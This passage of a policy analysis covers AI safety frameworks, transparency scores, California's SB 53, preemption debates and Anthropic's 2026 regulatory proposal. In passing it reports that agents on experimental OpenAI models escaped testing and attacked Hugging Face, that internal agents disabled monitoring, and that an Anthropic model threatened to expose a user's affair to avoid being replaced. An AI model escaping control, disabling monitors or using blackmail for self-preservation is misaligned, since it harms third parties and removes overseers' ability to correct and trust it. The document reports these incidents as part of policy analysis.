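For each criterion, a framework scored 0 percent if it did not mention the subject, 10 percent if it barely did, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent as the detail increased. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important, but weighted the four groups of criteria equally. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in the four groups, for an average of 34 percent.

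| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

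Some of the low scores reflect missing details that a company could easily add. For example, Anthropic got full marks for saying how often it would test its models, because its policy gave both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on that criterion.

Other omissions are more serious. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. A company could express this as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a described scenario, but most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A reader who doesn't know how much risk a company accepts can't tell whether its safeguards are strong enough, even if the framework describes them well.

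The frameworks also included almost nothing about how a company would discover dangers not already on its list. For the risk of losing control of a model, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had, and the median score for those safeguards was 6 percent. Outsiders had little formal role, and none of the twelve companies promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

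#### How to read the low scores

Stelling and colleagues called their standard "aspirational" and said low scores might be natural in such a young field. Airlines and nuclear plants developed their practices over decades, often after accidents. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore doesn't measure how close the company is to being as safe as it should be.

But the researchers did not think the frameworks' newness excused all their shortcomings. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. The gap between the median and the combined best practices is largest in governance, where companies could improve mostly by copying one another. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score only 28 percent, so companies have no good model to copy. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful to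 companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

The study measures what companies wrote, which can differ a lot from what they do. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high. It could also score well for promises it later breaks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

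Readers can use published frameworks to identify a company that has written almost nothing, but not to reliably rank companies that have written a lot. On their frameworks, Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, because Meta's promises were more explicit and DeepMind's were full of qualifications. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as safety research, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Someone who read only the frameworks would think the two companies were about equally careful.

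Two of the scores need extra caution. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

### What developers withhold about their models

In a framework, a company describes what it plans to do. To judge a particular model, outsiders also need facts about how the company built and tested it, and developers have become less willing to provide these. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

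A company's score on the index depends on how many of the 100 indicators its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, the model's properties and tests, and how people use it after release. Of the thirteen companies scored, seven prepared their own reports. The researchers had to gather the information for the other six, including Anthropic, although it was campaigning for a transparency law at the time.

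The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index's indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. xAI received only 14 points, which pulled the average down.

The newcomers explain only part of the decline. Six companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions and lower participation probably each account for some of this. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and many revealed new facts in it. Mistral, which fell furthest, did not submit one in 2025.

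Some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but in 2025 it no longer gave a figure. Anthropic's main argument for a law was that voluntary disclosure can shrink. The index supports that claim, but the 18-point drop overstates how much disclosure shrank.

Companies revealed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. They published much more about tests of abilities and risks, but often described their methods too briefly for others to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release.

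No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the questions may score well from memory, so a reader can't tell how much of the score reflects ability. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, a system card could report the score without disclosing the overlap.

The index is a poor guide to safety. It gives points for disclosing energy use and working conditions, which Anthropic's proposal deliberately leaves out. IBM scored highest by far, with 95, and the other top scorers were Writer and AI21 Labs. None of the three is among the developers that people worry about most. The training run that AI21 disclosed in 2024 was 0.6 percent of the size at which SB 53 begins to apply. But IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose much more than its competitors do and stay in business.

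### Changes that companies do not announce

Even a detailed framework is of limited use if the company can rewrite it without readers noticing. Zhu measured how often this happens by comparing each commitment across successive versions of the frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how firm it was, or what the company would do after a bad test result.

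Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions that Zhu traced. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts clearly identified 140 of them, mentioned only the general subject of another 134, and omitted the remaining 118. Companies therefore failed to announce 30 percent of the changes, or 64 percent if mentioning only the general subject does not count as announcing a change.

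Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI research speeding up substantially compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace. It replaced this with a speed-up compared with "historical rates", which is much vaguer, although its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter count, companies failed to announce 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu did not conclude that companies were hiding anything, because the people who write the summaries may just be more interested in what they have added.

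The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Claude models did the first round of classification and all the later checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. When other Claude models reclassified a sample of the changes, they mostly agreed on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but often disagreed on whether it had described the change clearly enough.

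SB 53 does not seem to have led companies to announce more of the changes they make to their safety frameworks. By the stricter count, companies failed to announce 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show that disclosure got worse. The law requires a company to publish a justification for a material change, but the company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

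The June 2026 revision of xAI's framework made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no published account of it, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a justification. But Zhu did not call this a violation, and xAI may rely on a different document to comply with the law.

Zhu would require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, a better record than any other company's, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but its explanation clearly identified only 28 of the changes and left out 27 others. One unmentioned change removed a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

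### The first alleged violation of SB 53

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI said it was complying and that the safeguards in question applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods.

The Midas Project did not think OpenAI could prove that the model lacked this ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Nolan that a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about following it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public action over the model appears to have followed.

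The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report, and the two seemed to conflict. But the documents could not settle the dispute, because that would have required someone to decide what the framework meant and test how well the model worked alone. ARI had pointed out this weakness in verification in 2025.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

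The largest official action so far concerns an incident that no system card covered. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and published a report on it in August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had told the public it tested such models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. He also accused the company of breaking its internal policies and of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

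OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is the best available evidence of how much a company can leave out of its public account. It does not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires companies to report only the most serious incidents, and to the state rather than the public.

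The suit's allegations remain unproven. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

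Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, rather than directly under SB 53. The fines are only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 of them to equal SB 53's maximum for one violation. But Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could affect the company much more than a fine.

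OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A disclosure law can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed, but it could require companies to say how they monitor models in testing and internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies describe what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. It suggests putting some of this in system cards and the rest in confidential reports to governments.

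### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Public scoring affects what companies publish. In the 2024 transparency index, companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. For most companies, the effect did not last. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a law that sets a minimum could do more than reputation to improve the worst documents. Neither would give companies much reason to exceed that minimum.

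Cases in which disclosure made a company more careful are harder to find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments better, restricted their internet access and added monitoring. In August it also asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attack prompted these steps, not a safety framework or a system card, although the publicity may have added to the pressure.

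The lawsuit may eventually have a stronger effect, because it makes reassuring statements risky. Bonta used OpenAI's public promises as evidence that it had misled people. But he also cited its more candid publications, including a report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A company that expects its admissions to appear in a lawsuit may publish fewer of them. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, which would prevent a company from protecting itself by staying quiet while a more open competitor took the blame.

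Lawmakers have responded more clearly than companies have. Newsom had said of SB 53 that it "does a little, not enough". Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This fits the view in *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. But the attack on Hugging Face probably persuaded more people than any framework did.

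Nobody has yet compared how companies behave with and without a disclosure law, and eleven months of SB 53 would be too short for a good comparison. Audits of whether companies ran the tests they had promised would provide the most useful evidence, but neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's 2025 framework requires such audits.

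## Why did Anthropic offer a federal standard instead of a moratorium on state laws?

In June 2025 no American state had a disclosure law for frontier models, and Congress was considering a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing one for ten years. Like the moratorium's supporters, Anthropic worried that companies might face fifty different sets of rules. Amodei proposed a national transparency standard instead, to get uniform rules without leaving the subject unregulated.

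### What the moratorium would have stopped

The moratorium was a short clause in a 1,038-page budget bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025. *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the clause, reprints it in full. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It reached well beyond chatbots, because an automated decision system could be any statistical program that produces a score or recommendation to guide a human decision.

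The moratorium exempted criminal penalties and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The drafters apparently also meant to spare general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology, such as a ban on fraud. But the exception was poorly drafted. Read literally, it covered a general law only if the law's main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, which is not the purpose of a fraud law.

The clause listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI. California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have fined a company for ignoring the law. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the clause barred only enforcement, but that states were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

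Most of the laws at risk had nothing to do with catastrophes. Cantwell's list includes Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, Colorado's ban on using algorithms to set rents, and a Washington law that lets people sue over fake sexual images of themselves. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Anthropic's standard would have replaced hardly any of them, so it was an alternative to the moratorium only for the largest developers and the most serious risks.

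### The broadband condition and the 99–1 vote

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to provisions that are mainly about the budget, so on 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal money. Axios (2025) reported that the new version would withhold broadband funds from states that wanted to regulate AI themselves.

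The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Cruz's text added $500 million to the program, and the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chaired, said that only states that chose to take some of this new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* quotes the committee as saying, "This pause in AI regulation is voluntary." In *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, the committee added that participating states could keep their "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection.

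In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, an analysis of the revised text, Cantwell argued that the condition would apply to much more money, putting the whole $42.45 billion program at risk. States had been allocated this money but had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, Utah could not have spent its $317 million until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new money. If she was right, the condition was voluntary only for a state that could afford to give up its broadband program.

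Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it. But the opposition was much broader. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all fifty states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

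Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected that the text would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night voting session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

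Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium valued their own states' AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, so the vote was not an endorsement of a federal transparency standard. Anthropic published its two-page framework on 7 July, three days after Trump signed the bill, when Congress was no longer choosing between the standard and the moratorium.

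### What Amodei proposed in the New York Times

Amodei's op-ed appeared on 5 June, the same day as the Senate committee's text. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes much of it. Amodei called the motives for the moratorium "understandable", because inconsistent state laws could be burdensome or weaken the United States in its competition with China. But he thought a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

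He also objected that the moratorium came with no federal plan. He wrote that this would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy.

In place of the moratorium, Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to require AI companies to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies, and disclose what they did about the results before releasing a model. To show what tests can reveal, he described one in which Anthropic's newest model learned from a user's emails that the user was having an affair, and threatened to expose it unless the user dropped plans to replace the model. Anthropic had published this result voluntarily. Amodei argued that a national standard would let Congress see such results from every developer and decide whether it needed to do more.

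Under Anthropic's proposal, states could pass their own laws until Congress passed a national standard, as long as those laws were "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". The national standard could then supersede them. This offered the moratorium's supporters the uniformity they wanted, but only after Congress had acted.

The argument about speed has held up well. Ten months after the op-ed, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, it would have made all three state frontier AI laws unenforceable until July 2035.

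The argument about the missing federal plan is a little less decisive, because Congress could have passed a federal standard during the ten-year moratorium. But the moratorium would have made this less likely. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to ask Congress for a single national one, and the moratorium would have largely removed that reason by leaving them with no rules in any state.

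Amodei's words were useful to people who wanted much more regulation than he did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted him alongside the Teamsters union and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

### The dispute over a patchwork of state laws

Some supporters of light regulation thought Amodei had misdescribed what the states were doing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, said that the leading state proposals included audits, assessments of algorithms and, in some cases, criminal penalties. In a post quoted by Reason, he argued that the real choice was between a "transparency-only federal floor" and "intrusive state regimes". He presumably meant a federal standard that replaced state rules, because a floor would still let states add the audits he disliked.

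Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute favoured national transparency rules but objected even to state laws as narrow as Amodei wanted. He said fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". If each state defined risks and tests differently, a company might publish many overlapping documents about the same model, and readers would struggle to tell which differences mattered.

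Eighteen months later, Chilson's prediction looks better than Mittelsteadt's. Only three states have passed frontier AI laws, and the laws are similar. In October 2025, the law firm Skadden suggested in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that other states might copy California. New York and Illinois then adopted California's thresholds for models and companies. The three laws differ on some duties, such as how quickly a company must report an incident, but a developer can probably write one safety framework that satisfies all of them. Companies have produced extra documents mostly by choice, as Anthropic did when it kept its scaling policy separate from its legal framework.

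But the states went beyond transparency. Illinois requires audits, and legislators in Massachusetts and California have proposed outside checks too. Chilson was therefore right that states would go further than Amodei had suggested, and Anthropic helped Illinois do so by supporting its law. He was less right about how intrusive the frontier laws would be, since all three punish violations with fines.

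His description fits Colorado's AI Act better. That law would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, asked Congress to preempt it. Amodei asked states in his op-ed to keep to narrow transparency rules, so he was not defending laws like Colorado's.

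Another complaint is that one or two large states can set the rules for everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He said that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including nearly 50 in California and more than 130 in New York. That count exaggerates the problem, because most bills never pass and few concern frontier developers. His point about large states is stronger, because a company that has to follow California's rules will often follow them everywhere, so states that prefer lighter rules lose the chance to try them.

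New York shows how hard it is to satisfy both complaints. Thierer quoted Governor Kathy Hochul as saying in September 2025 that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Lawmakers later rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. This change reduced the patchwork but gave California more influence over national policy.

Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and have federal agencies oversee the models' safety instead. He accepted that Congress might add light rules, including new transparency requirements. So he, Mittelsteadt and Amodei could all have accepted a national disclosure law. They disagreed mainly about whether states should be free to act until one existed.

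#### The fear of a weak federal law

Critics of the industry had the opposite worry. Five days after the op-ed, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, published *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They welcomed Amodei's opposition to the moratorium but warned of "an industry-scripted federal standard that would effectively eclipse state legislation". They thought a law that required basic disclosures and stopped states from demanding more could be as harmful as no law.

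Their precedent was the regulation of facial recognition. In 2019, as more people called for bans on police use of the technology, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and did not ban police use.

Later events give this worry some support. If Congress had enacted a disclosure standard in 2025 and let it supersede state laws, as Amodei proposed, Illinois probably could not have required audits in 2026. Amodei expected Congress to use the published information to decide on further steps, but under his proposal the states would have lost the power to act in the meantime.

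### How Anthropic's position on preemption changed

In October 2024, Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop. It argued that a federal law would be uniform, draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and computer security, and strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. Anthropic did not specify how strong a federal law had to be before it could displace state laws.

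The op-ed kept this order of preference and proposed a transparency standard as the federal law that would replace the states' rules. Congress had not taken up the idea by September 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic (2025) still preferred a federal solution to "a patchwork of state regulations", but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". SB 53 fitted the op-ed's plan fairly well because it was mainly a disclosure law. The law firm Steptoe notes that the bill's drafters had also allowed for possible later federal standards.

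In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Even then, federal law should displace state rules only on subjects Congress had expressly chosen to take over. Without such a law, the states should "retain full authority to legislate".

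The disclosure standard Amodei proposed in 2025 to replace state laws would not have met the test Anthropic set a year later, because the standard required no independent evaluation and gave the government no way to stop a dangerous release.

Amodei explained why he wanted stronger rules, but did not specifically explain the new condition on preemption. He wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but that the risks had since become clear. If so, the condition makes sense, because a disclosure law that overrode state laws would lock in rules that Anthropic now considered too weak.

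States had also begun passing frontier AI laws that a federal standard would displace. None existed in June 2025, but a year later SB 53 was in force, New York had a new act, and the governor of Illinois was about to sign a bill.

The new position put Anthropic at odds with the president, whose support it needed. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Trump wanted Congress to supersede state AI rules. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused earlier that year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist.

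### What the White House did about state AI laws

When Congress did not pass a moratorium, Trump tried to restrain the states himself. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and for action against the "most onerous" state laws until Congress passed that standard.

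A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list onerous state laws, including any that forced companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money.
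- After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempted conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempted state AI laws but spared those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

The penalty for states was a milder version of the condition the Senate had just rejected. The FCC standard sounds like Amodei's proposal, but the order did not say what companies would have to disclose. The instruction about the First Amendment also suggests that the administration wanted to limit disclosure rules at least as much as it wanted to write them.

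Most of this had not happened by 22 June 2026, when Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the order's progress for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Justice Department had set up its task force on time. But Commerce had not published its list or the conditions for broadband money, both due in March, so the FCC had no list to start from.

The task force did win one case. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court then blocked enforcement. But the case is weak evidence that courts would strike down SB 53. Colorado agreed to the pause before it had to defend the law fully, and the law covered discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Jung also pointed out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that the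 government had relied on a private company to bring this one.

The administration then turned back to Congress. In March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations for legislation. Under this plan, states could not regulate AI development, penalise developers when someone else used their models to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. They could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI.

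Gregory Szewczyk, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, said in Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast *The White House AI Framework* (2026) that the first of these bans was largely aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The plan offered very little to replace those laws. National security agencies would learn to understand frontier models and consult their developers, but companies would not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk, and Congress would not create a new body to regulate AI. On the same podcast, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described the plan as very broad preemption with very little federal policy. For frontier safety, this is close to the "worst of both worlds" that Amodei had warned about.

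Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics was more sympathetic. He said that letting fifty states regulate how companies train and design models would be "immensely expensive if it's even possible", but that states could still police how people use AI. This is a good argument against fifty different design rules, but a weaker one against SB 53, under which companies describe their own safety measures and the state doesn't tell them how to design models.

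### Four state rules under the June 2026 clause

Anthropic's preemption clause is easier to judge when applied to particular laws. Suppose a state has a disclosure law like SB 53, a yearly audit requirement like Illinois's, and a law, enforced with civil fines, that requires chatbots to block sexual conversations with children. The state also lets people sue for negligence, and a hospital there is suing an AI developer because criminals used the developer's model to break into the hospital's computers.

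If Congress then passes a frontier AI law, its effect on the state rule under Anthropic's clause depends on whether the federal law is strong enough to justify any preemption and whether it expressly takes over the subject that the state rule covers. Anthropic's examples of such subjects are catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting duties. The table compares two possible federal laws with the 2025 moratorium and the White House plan.

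| State rule | House moratorium, 2025 | White House plan, March 2026 | Anthropic's clause, if Congress only requires disclosure | Anthropic's clause, if Congress enacts Anthropic's whole 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Falls | Falls | Survives | Mostly falls |
| Audit duty | Falls | Falls | Survives | Probably falls |
| Child-safety law for chatbots | Falls | Unclear | Survives | Survives |
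| The hospital's claim for damages | Unclear | May fall | Survives | Survives |

If Congress required only disclosure, all four rules would stay in force, because the federal law would be weaker than what Anthropic proposes. The developer would have to comply with both the federal and the state disclosure rules. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept some of the patchwork that Amodei had worried about in 2025 rather than lose stronger state laws.

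If Congress enacts the whole 2026 framework, the federal law would preempt most of the state disclosure law, because it would require companies to publish the same kind of information. The state could probably still require basic disclosures from smaller developers, since the federal duties apply only to large ones. Any whistleblower protections would probably remain too, because the framework expressly preserves existing state protections.

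The audit duty is less clear-cut. If the state's auditor assesses catastrophic risk, the duty overlaps with the independent evaluation that federal law would now require, so it would be preempted. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, the company could argue that this is a form of testing, and the state could disagree. Anthropic wants courts to resolve such doubts in favour of the state, so a narrow audit might survive.

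The child-safety law would survive under Anthropic's proposal because it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic does not want courts to infer that Congress meant to take over all AI regulation. It is less clear whether the law would survive under the White House plan, which would spare "generally applicable" laws protecting children. Bullock thought this wording deliberately left out laws written specifically for AI, such as this one, but Szewczyk had heard arguments for both readings. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked the law because the law regulates AI directly and carries no criminal penalty.

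The hospital could continue its lawsuit under Anthropic's clause even if the developer had followed every federal rule. Compliance would not give the developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption that it had acted properly, but the developer could offer it as evidence that it had been careful. This is a notable concession from Anthropic, which might be the defendant in such a case. Under the White House plan the claim might fail, because the criminals were a third party and a court could decide that damages would penalise the developer for their crime.

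The clause would not settle who decides whether a federal law is strong enough. Anthropic addressed it to Congress, which would be judging its own bill. The standard is also vague. Anthropic was firm about independent evaluation but offered only a range of options for blocking dangerous models, from fines to bans on further releases. A bill that let an agency impose fines but not stop a release might or might not meet the standard, depending on which option counts as the "strongest". Four months later, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which would displace all three state frontier laws.

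## Why did Anthropic ask for more than transparency in 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for independent testing of frontier models and a government power to block or deter dangerous releases, neither of which was in its 2025 framework. Amodei said the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. But when Anthropic's draft bill based on the new proposal leaked in October, many supporters of stricter AI laws found it too weak, and some thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

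### Amodei's explanation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described a problem that legislators face with any new technology. They usually lack the information to write good rules early on, but if they wait until the technology's effects are understood, those effects may be hard to manage. He thought this problem was especially bad for AI in 2023 and 2024.

Transparency was supposed to give legislators the information they lacked about the risks, so that they could later write narrow rules. By June 2026, Amodei thought the time for such rules had come. He wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that the country needed "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

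His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April because of its hacking ability. He expected biological risks next, and serious risks from models acting on their own not long after. So he had strong evidence for the hacking risk, but the other dangers were still mostly forecasts. The attack on Hugging Face, which is much better evidence about loss of control, came a month after the essay.

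Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do by testing the model itself, not from documents that a law required competitors to publish, so transparency laws had little to do with this change of mind. Amodei also slightly overstated Anthropic's earlier position. He wrote that the transparency approach included reports of critical safety incidents, which is true of SB 53 but not of the federal framework Anthropic published in July 2025.

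Anthropic may also have asked for more because politics had changed and it thought it could now get more. Amodei wrote that evidence of danger and a public backlash against unregulated AI had made policymakers "unusually open" to acting. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI, which Quartz (2026) described as calling for voluntary measures, and Amodei welcomed it as a small step towards a larger role for government.

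The company also had its own interests at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, preparing to go public, and watching Congress negotiate over preemption. These interests gave Anthropic good reason to want a say in the debate, but they are a poor explanation for its proposal that the government be able to block Anthropic's own products.

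### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei wanted to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Aircraft, cars and drugs are essential to a modern economy, but they can kill many people if a company designs them badly. He proposed that frontier models also have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards.

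He left open whether the testers would work for a government agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second approach is known as regulatory markets, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed a version of it years earlier.

The comparison with aviation fits the size of the danger better than the state of the science. Aviation regulators can test a wing against standards that engineers have refined over decades. Nobody has comparable standards for whether a model might escape its developer's control, and Amodei did not claim otherwise. He also thought the comparison might not last. If AI systems came to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, he wrote, governments might need more aggressive measures than he was proposing. He gave the example of severe biological risks, which may be much harder to manage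 than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

### The risks in the Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. Anthropic admitted that it was more confident about some parts than others, and that the framework mixed established ideas with new ones. It lists four risks that developers would have to test for:

- biological weapons;
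- offensive cyber operations, or hacking;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development, meaning AI that does research which could speed up or worsen the other three.

Adding hacking corrected the strangest omission from the 2025 framework. Automated research is dangerous mainly because it might lead to other dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that can design better models could quickly produce one that is much better at hacking, leaving evaluators little time to notice.

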